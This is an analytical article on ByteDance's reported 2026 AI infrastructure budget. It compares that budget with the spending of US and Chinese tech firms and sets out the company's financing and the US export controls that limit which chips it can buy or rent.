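TrendForce published its $830 billion forecast on 6 May, three days before the South China Morning Post's report and three weeks before Bloomberg's, so it cannot have drawn on either. The latest press figure at the time was the preliminary 160 billion yuan, although TrendForce may have heard from suppliers about larger orders.

The forecast left $40–70 billion for the four Chinese companies. A $70 billion budget for ByteDance would have used up all of that, leaving nothing for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

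TrendForce doesn't seem to have used the $70 billion figure in August either. Its forecast that month left about $90 billion for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined. If ByteDance spent $70 billion, the other three would have $20 billion between them. Asia Tech Review put 2025 spending at $19 billion for Alibaba and $12 billion for Tencent, so their combined spending would have had to fall by more than a third, even if Baidu spent nothing. TrendForce's higher October total left more room for a large ByteDance budget.

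### What ByteDance spent in 2025

Estimates of ByteDance's 2025 spending range from about $21 billion to $25 billion, and none comes from published accounts.

| Source | Spending in 2025 | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 150 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) | A budget reported in January 2025 |
| Financial Times | about 150 billion yuan ($21.3 billion) | Reported just before the end of the year |
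| TrendForce | about $23 billion (implied) | The difference between its 2025 totals with and without ByteDance |
| Asia Tech Review and Rallies | about $25 billion | No stated source |
| Bloomberg | less than $35 billion (implied) | $70 billion would be "more than double" |

These figures can differ without contradicting each other. The Financial Times figure matches the budget reported eleven months earlier, so it could be that budget rather than what ByteDance had spent. SiliconANGLE described the 150 billion yuan as spending on AI infrastructure, while Reuters gave the same amount for all capital spending. The higher dollar estimates may include spending that the others leave out, or may only reflect the stronger yuan. At 6.77 yuan to the dollar, 150 billion yuan is $22.2 billion.

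Bloomberg's "more than double" could describe the whole range. $70 billion would be 2.8 times 2025 spending of $25 billion, which most writers would call nearly triple, but $59 billion, the bottom of the range that Asia Tech Review attributed to Bloomberg, would be 2.4 times. The phrase therefore doesn't mean that ByteDance spent close to $35 billion in 2025.

TrendForce's implied figure of roughly $23 billion for ByteDance is in the middle of the press estimates, but its total for the four Chinese companies looks slightly low. Its 2025 base implies about $50 billion for all four, while adding $23 billion for ByteDance to Asia Tech Review's figures for Alibaba and Tencent gives $54 billion before counting Baidu. This gap is within the uncertainty of the calculation.

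The choice of base affects the growth rate much more. Spending of $70 billion in 2026 would be an increase of 180 percent from $25 billion or about 230 percent from $21.3 billion.

### Why ByteDance wanted to spend more

One of the South China Morning Post's sources said ByteDance raised its budget to 200 billion yuan because of its growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips, but didn't say how much each contributed. If higher component prices made up 13 percent of ByteDance's budget, the share Microsoft reported for its own, they would account for about 26 billion yuan, or roughly two-thirds of the 40 billion yuan increase. This is only an illustration, because ByteDance buys different equipment and may pay different prices, but it suggests the 25 percent increase in spending might have bought much less than 25 percent more computing.

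Memory prices can't explain most of the increase from 200 billion yuan to $70 billion, because the additional 274 billion yuan would exceed the entire earlier budget. Bloomberg attributed the increase to ByteDance's desire to lead the Chinese AI market and challenge the top US companies abroad.

Heavy use of ByteDance's AI products also increases its need for computing power. Its Doubao chatbot ranked first among AI apps in China by monthly users and downloads in late 2025, according to QuestMobile data reported by Pandaily. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that ByteDance's models were processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, compared with 43 trillion at Google. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and companies use token counts as a rough measure of how much work their models do. Token counts are a poor guide to cost, because a small model can cost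 far less per token than a large one.

ByteDance also sells other businesses access to its models. It hoped the popularity of its Seedance video models would increase revenue from its AI and cloud services, according to a person familiar with the company cited in IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the US technology publication The Information.

### How it would pay

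Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance would pay for much of the spending from the roughly $50 billion of profit it made in 2025. If it spends the full $70 billion, it will need at least $20 billion from elsewhere.

Reports of the 2025 profit differ even more than reports of the spending. The Information put it at $42 billion, 27 percent more than in 2024, according to IT之家. But according to an April 2026 headline on DoNews' *字节跳动* page, net profit fell by more than 70 percent because of AI investment. The Information's figures imply a 2024 profit of about $33 billion, and a 70 percent fall from that level would leave less than $10 billion. The reports must be using different measures of profit, or one of them is wrong. A $10 billion profit would make Bloomberg's account of the funding impossible, while $42 billion would cover most of the $70 billion.

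Profit is also only a rough guide to the cash available. ByteDance had to pay for its 2025 equipment out of the cash it earned that year, so it may already have spent some of the $50 billion, but it was still earning money in 2026.

In June, ByteDance began talks with banks about borrowing. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026) described a three-year loan that the company could extend to five years. When banks offered more than $30 billion, ByteDance raised the loan from $20 billion to $29.6 billion, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Its previous large offshore loan, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion.

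The new loan was also cheaper. ByteDance would initially pay 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate, compared with 0.85 points on its earlier offshore loans. The banks evidently had few doubts about being repaid. The loan shows that ByteDance could afford a large budget, but not that it had approved one, because the stated use, "general corporate purposes", could include AI equipment or almost anything else.

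### What has happened since May

On 3 September, more than three months after Bloomberg's report, 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) described the $70 billion as only under consideration. It also said that the banks were still confirming their shares of the loan and that ByteDance hadn't signed the agreement. 钛媒体's *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* reported the same day that the company had not responded. On 15 September, IT之家 described the loan as money that ByteDance had recently borrowed.

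ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 as it increased its investment in AI, according to three people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue rose about 30 percent to $120 billion. Together, these figures imply that total costs rose by about $29 billion, or 40 percent. ByteDance did not comment on the results, according to *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (吕, 2026).

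Because of depreciation, the fall in profit can't show how much equipment ByteDance bought. If it had bought $35 billion of servers evenly through the first half and depreciated them over five years, they would have reduced its profit by less than $2 billion by the end of June. Most of the extra $29 billion must have come from other costs, which could include staff, marketing, rented computing and depreciation on older equipment.

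By November, the wording had become firmer. 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) reported on 12 November that a plan to invest up to $70 billion was central to ByteDance's AI strategy. It again cited unnamed people and didn't say what period the plan covered. It also said that co-founder Zhang Yiming had recently told AI staff at a meeting that ByteDance could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, but not before 2029 or 2030. Given that timeline, the $70 billion could be a budget for several years, but it could equally be the same 2026 figure that Bloomberg reported in May.

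ByteDance was still considering new projects that month, including a second phase of its data centre in Brazil, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). 丁 reported that spending could rise to $100 billion in 2027 if economic and business conditions stay favourable. ByteDance does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the $70 billion or $100 billion figures.

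The research firm Rhodium Group expects AI infrastructure spending by 13 listed Chinese companies to rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan, according to Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*. The total excludes ByteDance, which isn't listed on a stock exchange.

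## How does ByteDance's spending compare with that of the US companies?

If ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026, it will spend slightly more than Oracle, half as much as Meta, and between 30 and 40 percent as much as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If it spends $30 billion, it will spend less than half as much as Oracle and probably less than Tencent.

The table shows each of ByteDance's three reported budgets as a share of each US company's spending outlook in early May, then shows the largest budget as a share of the latest guidance. It uses the midpoint where a company gave a range. The percentages were calculated for this comparison.

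| | May outlook | $23 billion (160 billion yuan) | $30 billion (200 billion yuan) | $70 billion | Latest outlook | $70 billion against the latest outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | 12% | 15% | 35% | $220 billion | 32% |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | 12% | 16% | 37% | $170 billion | 41% |
| Google | $185 billion | 12% | 16% | 38% | $200 billion | 35% |
| Meta | $135 billion | 17% | 22% | 52% | $140 billion | 50% |
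| Oracle | $50 billion | 46% | 60% | 140% | about $64 billion | 109% |

The $30 billion is a reported minimum and the $70 billion is a reported maximum, so the true shares could be anywhere between the two columns. If Amazon's outlook is the $230 billion given in TrendForce's May release, $70 billion is 30 percent of Amazon's spending instead of 35 percent.

ByteDance's spending rose as a share of Microsoft's between May and October only because Microsoft's outlook fell. About three-quarters of that fall came from a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases. With the leases excluded by that change added back, ByteDance's $70 billion is 38 percent of Microsoft's latest outlook.

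Oracle is the US company closest to ByteDance in size, but its 2026 spending is uncertain. The $50 billion figure covers its fiscal year to May 2026, and the $64 billion figure is a rough conversion to the calendar year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the 2026 spending of five tech giants at up to $828 billion. Subtracting $740 billion, the top of the guidance from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, leaves $88 billion for the fifth company, presumably Oracle. If so, ByteDance would spend about 80 percent as much as Oracle, even with the $70 billion budget.

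ByteDance would be about a year behind Meta in capital spending, since Meta spent $70–73 billion in 2025. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Alphabet would spend $70 billion in about four months.

### ByteDance's share of the nine-company total

TrendForce didn't publish the amount it included for ByteDance in its $830 billion forecast. If it used roughly the original budget of $23 billion, ByteDance made up about 3 percent of the total. With $30 billion instead, the total would be $837 billion and ByteDance's share just under 4 percent. With $70 billion, the total would be about $877 billion and the share 8 percent.

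In August, TrendForce expected the five US companies to account for nearly 90 percent of its $886.7 billion total. That left about $90 billion for the four Chinese companies, up more than 80 percent from about $50 billion in 2025. TrendForce expected ByteDance, which spent roughly $23 billion in 2025, to have the largest increase of the four.

These statements limit what TrendForce could have expected ByteDance to spend. If "largest increase" refers to dollars, ByteDance must account for at least a quarter of the $40 billion rise and spend at least $33 billion. If it refers to percentages, ByteDance's spending must grow by more than 80 percent, to above $41 billion. If the other three companies spend only as much as in 2025, ByteDance would account for the whole rise and spend $63 billion. TrendForce's August figures therefore fit a ByteDance budget between the two reported in May.

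That was before Alibaba and Tencent reported how fast their own spending was growing.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

The three listed Chinese companies are on course to spend a combined $73 billion or so in 2026, more than ByteDance's largest reported budget. The table gives amounts in billions of yuan and converts the yearly totals at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate Alibaba used for the September quarter.

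| | January–September 2026 | Full year, at the latest quarterly pace | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 166 | about 248 | $37 billion |
| Alibaba | about 146 | about 197 | $29 billion |
| Baidu | about 34 | about 46 | $7 billion |
| All three | about 347 | about 490 | $73 billion |

Tencent's figures are the most reliable. Tencent (2026) reported capital spending of 166.2 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up from 59.6 billion a year earlier. The company spent almost half of that, 81.4 billion yuan, in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

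Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, 75 percent more than a year earlier, according to 李's *阿里Q2营收同比增9%略超预期*. It spent 50.5 billion in the September quarter, up 60 percent. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports that Alibaba attributed the latest increase to faster expansion of its computing capacity, higher component prices, demand for CPUs to run AI agents, and the timing of purchases.

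The figure for Alibaba's spending in the March quarter is an estimate. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, put Alibaba's spending for the year to March 2026 at 126 billion yuan. The company spent about 70 billion of this in the first two quarters, which leaves an average of 28 billion for each of the last two.

Baidu's row is based on the assumption that its spending in every quarter matches the June quarter's. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* put spending in that quarter at 11.4 billion yuan, nearly triple the year before.

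The estimates for the first half of the year add up to 203 billion yuan. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* gives 208 billion for the same three companies, so the errors are probably small.

The fourth quarter could still differ. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that quarterly cash spending had peaked and might stay near that level through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. But Tencent paid 65.1 billion yuan in cash for capex in the third quarter, well below the 81.4 billion it recorded, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). If Tencent's capex falls to 65.1 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, the three companies' total for the year will be about $2 billion lower.

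With a budget of 200 billion yuan, ByteDance would spend less than Tencent and about as much as Alibaba. With $70 billion, it would spend nearly twice as much as Tencent, and more in one year than the 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) that Alibaba said in February 2025 it would invest over three years.

Outside researchers seem to assume a budget well above 200 billion yuan. In September, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) described ByteDance as the largest spender among Chinese companies. Rhodium Group expected China's AI capex to grow in 2026 and said ByteDance's upgraded plan contributed more to that growth than any other company's. A rise from 150 billion to 200 billion yuan would be unlikely to make ByteDance the largest contributor, because Tencent's spending had already risen by 38 billion yuan in the first half alone.

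Rhodium's comment also suggests that its 932 billion yuan forecast for China's AI capex includes ByteDance, although ByteDance is not among the 13 listed firms that Rhodium surveyed.

### Does $70 billion fit in TrendForce's totals?

The $70 billion is too high to be consistent with TrendForce's August total, which leaves $90 billion for the Chinese companies. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spend $73 billion of that, $17 billion remains for ByteDance, less than it spent in 2025. Even if "nearly 90%" means that the US companies' share is 88%, the Chinese companies' total would be $106 billion, which would leave $33 billion for ByteDance.

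TrendForce's total for the Chinese companies now looks too low whichever of ByteDance's reported budgets is used, mostly because of the other three companies. TrendForce published its forecast on 3 August, more than two weeks before Alibaba reported its June quarter and over three months before Tencent announced its record third quarter.

TrendForce's October total of $957 billion is large enough to include $70 billion for ByteDance. 金融界's report on that forecast doesn't give separate figures for the US and Chinese companies. But if the four largest US companies meet their guidance and Oracle spends $64 billion, about $163 billion is left for the Chinese companies. Subtracting $73 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu leaves about $90 billion for ByteDance.

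These figures also raise the likely 2026 total for all nine companies. The $884 billion estimate, based on the US companies' October guidance, included $90 billion for the four Chinese companies. Those four now look likely to spend $103 billion if ByteDance spends $30 billion, or $143 billion if it spends $70 billion. The nine-company total would then be between $897 billion and $937 billion, mostly above the earlier range of $875–905 billion. ByteDance would account for 3 to 7.5 percent of that total, and TrendForce's October forecast would be only 2 to 7 percent too high.

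The credit rating agency Moody's forecast a similar amount of Chinese spending, with capex at China's leading technology companies rising from about $65 billion in 2025 to $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026). This forecast doesn't independently support the $70 billion figure, because Moody's cited Bloomberg's report of that figure. Moody's also expected the six largest US companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026, roughly six times as much as their Chinese peers.

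### How heavy is the burden?

ByteDance's revenue is about two-thirds of Microsoft's, so size alone doesn't explain its smaller capex. ByteDance's revenue was about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, or $240 billion a year at that pace. Microsoft's was $90 billion in the April–June quarter, or $360 billion a year.

Capex of $70 billion would be about 29 percent of ByteDance's revenue, and $30 billion would be about 13 percent. Microsoft's capex was about 46 percent of its revenue in the April–June quarter. To match that, ByteDance would have to spend about $110 billion a year. Tencent's capex was 39 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, a larger share than ByteDance's would be with its largest reported budget.

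Measuring capex against profit changes the comparison, because ByteDance keeps less of its revenue. Its net profit margin fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2024 and 16.7 percent in the first half of 2026, 吕 reported. At the first-half pace, its 2026 profit would be $40 billion. Capex of $30 billion would be 75 percent of that profit, and capex of $70 billion would be 175 percent. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 196 percent of its profit.

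Operating cash flow is a better guide than profit to what a company can afford. It is usually higher than profit because depreciation reduces profit but uses no cash. Caixin Global reported that Meta had capex of $31.1 billion and free cash flow of $784 million in the second quarter. Its operations therefore brought in about $31.9 billion, 98 percent of which went to capex. Alphabet's capex was 121 percent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter.

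ByteDance hasn't published its operating cash flow. If it were as high relative to profit as Alphabet's was in the third quarter, it would be about $65 billion a year. Capex of $70 billion would equal 108 percent of that, and capex of $30 billion about 46 percent. The actual percentages would probably be higher, because ByteDance has bought much less equipment than Alphabet and so has less depreciation to add back to profit.

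Capital spending is a heavier burden for Alibaba. In the June quarter, its operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan, according to 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), about a third of its capex. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴第二财季资本开支同比增长60% 自由现金流净流出扩大至345亿元* (2026) reports a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. Alibaba can sustain this for a while because it had 474.5 billion yuan of cash and other liquid investments at the end of June.

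Tencent had 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt in September 2025, and 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash a year later.

The US companies are under financial pressure too. Rhodium Group found that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The five companies raised a net $163 billion from debt in those six months, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan is large for an Asian company, but it would cover less than half of a $70 billion budget.

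### Renting hides some of ByteDance's computing

Capital spending probably understates ByteDance's size relative to the US companies. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance uses about a fifth of the data centre capacity that developers have delivered in China and rents nearly all of that capacity. Its capital spending therefore excludes most of the cost of the buildings.

Comparing only spending on servers would avoid this problem, but ByteDance doesn't publish that figure. Alphabet's spending gives a rough idea of how much the problem could matter. About 60 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers, which would be about $120 billion in 2026. If ByteDance spent its whole $70 billion on servers, its server spending would be 58 percent of Alphabet's, while its total capex would be 35 percent of Alphabet's.

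Bloomberg reported that ByteDance's $70 billion would also pay for building data centres. The US companies rent data centres too. According to Moody's, the six largest have about $1.2 trillion of data centre lease commitments, including more than $820 billion for leases that haven't started.

### Does ByteDance spend like a US company?

Asia Tech Review wrote in May that ByteDance was spending on AI "like a US company" and keeping pace with its US rivals. 丁 made the milder claim in September that ByteDance's investment was moving closer to that of the largest data centre companies. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* called ByteDance's numbers "modest" compared with the roughly $725 billion planned by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

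Much of the disagreement arises because the sources used different budgets for ByteDance. The Decoder used $30 billion, which is 4 percent of $725 billion. Asia Tech Review and 丁 used about $70 billion, which is almost 10 percent. Asia Tech Review also compared ByteDance with Meta's old guidance of $115–135 billion, which Meta had raised a month earlier.

If ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, it would keep pace with the US companies in growth rate. Its capex would rise about 180 percent from $25 billion in 2025, compared with a planned increase of about 119 percent at Alphabet, the fastest-growing of the four largest US spenders. But with a budget of 200 billion yuan, ByteDance's capex would rise only 33 percent in yuan, more slowly than at any of the four.

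In dollars, ByteDance would fall further behind all four even with the larger budget. The gap with Meta would widen from about $47 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2026, and the gap with Amazon from $107 billion to $150 billion. The companies are competing to build computing capacity, and dollar gaps measure the difference in what they can buy better than growth rates do.

With a $70 billion budget, ByteDance would be more comparable to the US companies in spending relative to operating cash flow than in dollars spent. The budget would probably exceed its operating cash flow, as capex did at Alphabet in the third quarter, but only Oracle among the US companies in TrendForce's total is likely to spend so little. A $30 billion budget would not be comparable by either measure.

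The reported plans for 2027 wouldn't close the gap either. If ByteDance spends $100 billion that year, the highest figure in press reports, it will account for about 6.5 percent of the $1.531 trillion that TrendForce forecasts for the nine companies. In 2026, spending of $70 billion would be 7.3 percent of TrendForce's total.

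## What can ByteDance buy with the money?

ByteDance can probably buy less computing with each dollar than a US company. US export rules keep it from buying Nvidia's newest chips, and the older US chips it is known to have licences for would use up only a small part of its budget. It therefore has to spend much of its chip money on Chinese suppliers or its own designs. Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia computing abroad, but rent is a running cost, so it doesn't count as capex. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals.

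### Which US chips ByteDance may buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, eased the rules for some older chips. It now considers licence applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

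The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than the GB300 and Rubin systems the US companies are buying. Sellers must show that exports won't reduce the supply for US customers, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, he asked for 25 percent of the revenue. The government then set a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and similar chips, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect the tariff.

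A US licence is only half of what ByteDance needs, because China also controls what comes in. Beijing wants Chinese companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect demand for domestic chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told companies that they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But Hong Kong can't supply enough power for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 90,000 of them would need about 117 megawatts. (The 1.3 kilowatts is an assumption. The chip alone draws up to 0.7.)

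### How many it has received

In late February, a US official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By July, shipments had begun, but another official described the number as "very few" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

ByteDance had permission to buy many more. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that US companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance and 75,000 AMD chips for one of its subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).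 The records, which date from 11 May, list all of these chips as approved but not shipped.

The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. It put the US limit at 100,000 H200s per company, above the 75,000 in the May records. BIS may have approved more chips after May, or the newspaper's sources may have given a round number.

Nvidia then stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after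 Huang's exit* (2026) that China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries.

At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s across all of Nvidia's Chinese customers. ByteDance may therefore have received more than 10,000 by late October, but it can't have received nearly enough to use up its budget. The table compares its reported deliveries and approvals with the lowest and highest budgets reported in May, using the same assumed price for Nvidia's and AMD's chips.

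| | Chips | Cost at $30,000 each | Share of $30 billion | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s received by August | 10,000 | $0.3 billion | 1% | 0.4% |
| Nvidia chips approved by May | 75,000 | $2.25 billion | 7.5% | 3% |
| Nvidia and AMD chips approved by May | 150,000 | $4.5 billion | 15% | 6% |

In February, TrendForce estimated that ByteDance would spend more than half of its 2026 investment on AI chips. That would be more than $15 billion of a $30 billion budget, or more than $35 billion of a $70 billion one. Even if both suppliers had delivered every chip in the May records, ByteDance would have had most of that money left.

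### Chinese chips and ByteDance's own designs

TrendForce expected the H200 to be a key chip for ByteDance's AI servers in 2026 if US and Chinese rules allowed it. It also expected the company to use more Chinese chips, and named Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, as a supplier. The Decoder reported that by May, ByteDance was turning increasingly to Chinese chips to reduce its political risks and satisfy the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips were leading their home market by August.

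None of these reports gives the number of Chinese chips ByteDance has ordered or their price. The size of the orders matters because a Chinese chip can cost less than an H200 but still provide less computing for the money, once you count the servers, networking and electricity it needs.

ByteDance is also designing its own chips. In August, TrendForce listed custom chips as one of the three main uses of the company's investment, along with large data centres and GPU clusters. A company that designs its own chip doesn't pay another designer's profit margin, and it can leave out features it doesn't need. Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, and TrendForce expected servers with TPUs to make up nearly 78 percent of the AI servers shipped to Google in 2026.

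Meta's experience is less encouraging. TrendForce's supply chain sources said that problems in tuning software and hardware to work together could hold back shipments of Meta's chips, even though Meta can use any manufacturer it likes. ByteDance can't choose freely, because US rules require a foreign factory making an advanced chip to presume that the chip is a restricted data centre chip unless there is evidence otherwise. The November rule gives Chinese designers fewer ways to provide that evidence. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the limits can depend on where the designer's parent company has its headquarters. Designing the chip at a foreign subsidiary may therefore not help.

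ByteDance could have its chips made in China instead. It would then compete for factory space with the Chinese chip companies that supply it.

### What $10 billion buys

A worked example shows how the routes differ. All its prices and performance figures are assumed round numbers, and the Chinese chip and the ByteDance design are hypothetical.

- An H200 costs $30,000, and ByteDance pays the whole 25 percent tariff, or $7,500.
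- A Chinese chip costs $15,000 and does half as much work as an H200.
- A ByteDance design also does half as much work. It costs $1 billion to develop and $8,000 per chip to make.
- Every chip needs another $10,000 of server parts and networking.
- Renting an H200 abroad costs $2.50 an hour.

| Route | Cost per chip | Chips for $10 billion | Computing, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 bought under licence | $47,500 | 211,000 | 211,000 |
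| Chinese chip | $25,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| ByteDance's own design | $18,000, after development | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| H200 rented abroad | $21,900 a year | 457,000 for one year | 457,000 for one year |

ByteDance could spend about $3.6 billion on H200s with a licence for 75,000 chips, or about $4.8 billion with a licence for 100,000. The rest of the $10 billion would have to go to the other routes.

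Without the tariff, $10 billion would buy 250,000 H200s. Two of the Chinese chips match one H200 and together cost the same $30,000, but they need two sets of server parts, so the money would buy a fifth less computing. If each $15,000 Chinese chip did only a third as much work as an H200, the $10 billion would buy the equivalent of 133,000 H200s.

Designing its own chip looks best here, but only because ByteDance spreads the development cost over half a million chips. If it made 50,000, development alone would add $20,000 per chip. Each chip would then cost $38,000, much more than the licensed chip, and do half the work of an H200.

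Renting gives ByteDance the most computing in the first year but leaves it with no chips when the contract ends. The same $10 billion would rent about 91,000 H200s for five years. That rent covers electricity, buildings and staff, though, which ByteDance would have to pay for separately if it owned the chips.

A US company can also spend its $10 billion on Nvidia's newer systems instead of H200s, an advantage the example leaves out. The gap between ByteDance and its US rivals is therefore probably larger than in the table, but these assumptions aren't enough to calculate how much larger.

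### The data centres abroad

ByteDance's reported foreign projects include one in Thailand worth $25 billion and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder. It is also investing in Malaysia and considering an expansion in Brazil.

These sums can't simply be added to ByteDance's 2026 budget or counted as part of it, because companies usually build and fill a large data centre site in stages over several years, and The Decoder gives no yearly breakdown. Together the Thai and Finnish projects come to $26.2 billion, or 87 percent of a $30 billion budget. If, for illustration, ByteDance spread the Thai project evenly over five years, it would cost $5 billion a year, or 17 percent of a $30 billion budget and 7 percent of a $70 billion one.

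US export rules still apply to ByteDance at these sites. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell advanced US chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it planned to use them. The November rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds a licence requirement for shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Brazil, Singapore and Indonesia, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. ByteDance has projects in three of the five countries.

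Finland is not on the list. ByteDance can build there and in the other countries, but a building without good chips is of little use to an AI company.

### Computing rented abroad

Until November, renting was the easiest way around the chip restrictions. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. One provider, the Singapore company Megaspeed, sold Chinese firms computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

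ByteDance's capex normally excludes this rent, and the only figures for the size of the rental business cover the whole industry. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, Technopolis News reported. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu look likely to spend $103–143 billion on capex in 2026. The two amounts cover different years and different buyers, and the Jefferies estimate may include lost sales to customers with no link to China. The estimate still suggests that Chinese companies have been using a lot of computing that isn't counted in their own capex, though ByteDance's share is unknown.

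Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips for a data centre abroad needs a US licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H200s, which would cost about $23 million at $30,000 each.

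That is tiny for a company of ByteDance's size. A landlord also can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

Under the rule, BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule will therefore have little effect on what ByteDance can rent in 2026, but it could have a large effect in 2027.

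ByteDance's capex could also rise if it has to replace rented chips with its own, because that spending would move from running costs to capex. Part of any increase in 2027 would then replace computing it was already using.

### What works in ByteDance's favour

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the rule on rented computing. Social media companies and online shops use this software to choose what each person sees, as TikTok does for its video feed. ByteDance may therefore be able to keep renting US chips abroad for part of its largest business and save its Chinese chips for training AI models. But the exemption doesn't appear to cover the separate licence requirement for shipments to Thailand, Malaysia and Brazil.

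ByteDance also spends a larger share of its capex directly on chips. TrendForce estimates that over half goes to AI chips alone, while Alphabet's 60 percent for servers includes their memory, processors and other parts. ByteDance can do this partly because it rents most of its data centre space in China, though the rent is still an expense.

Cheaper electricity and construction in China could make up some of the difference in chip costs, but probably not much. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip drawing 1.3 kilowatts uses about $4,600 of electricity over five years. In the example above, an H200 with its server parts costs $40,000 without the tariff, so a US company would pay about $44,600 for the hardware and power. ByteDance would need two of the Chinese chips to do the same work, and that hardware would cost $50,000, so it would pay more even if its electricity were free.

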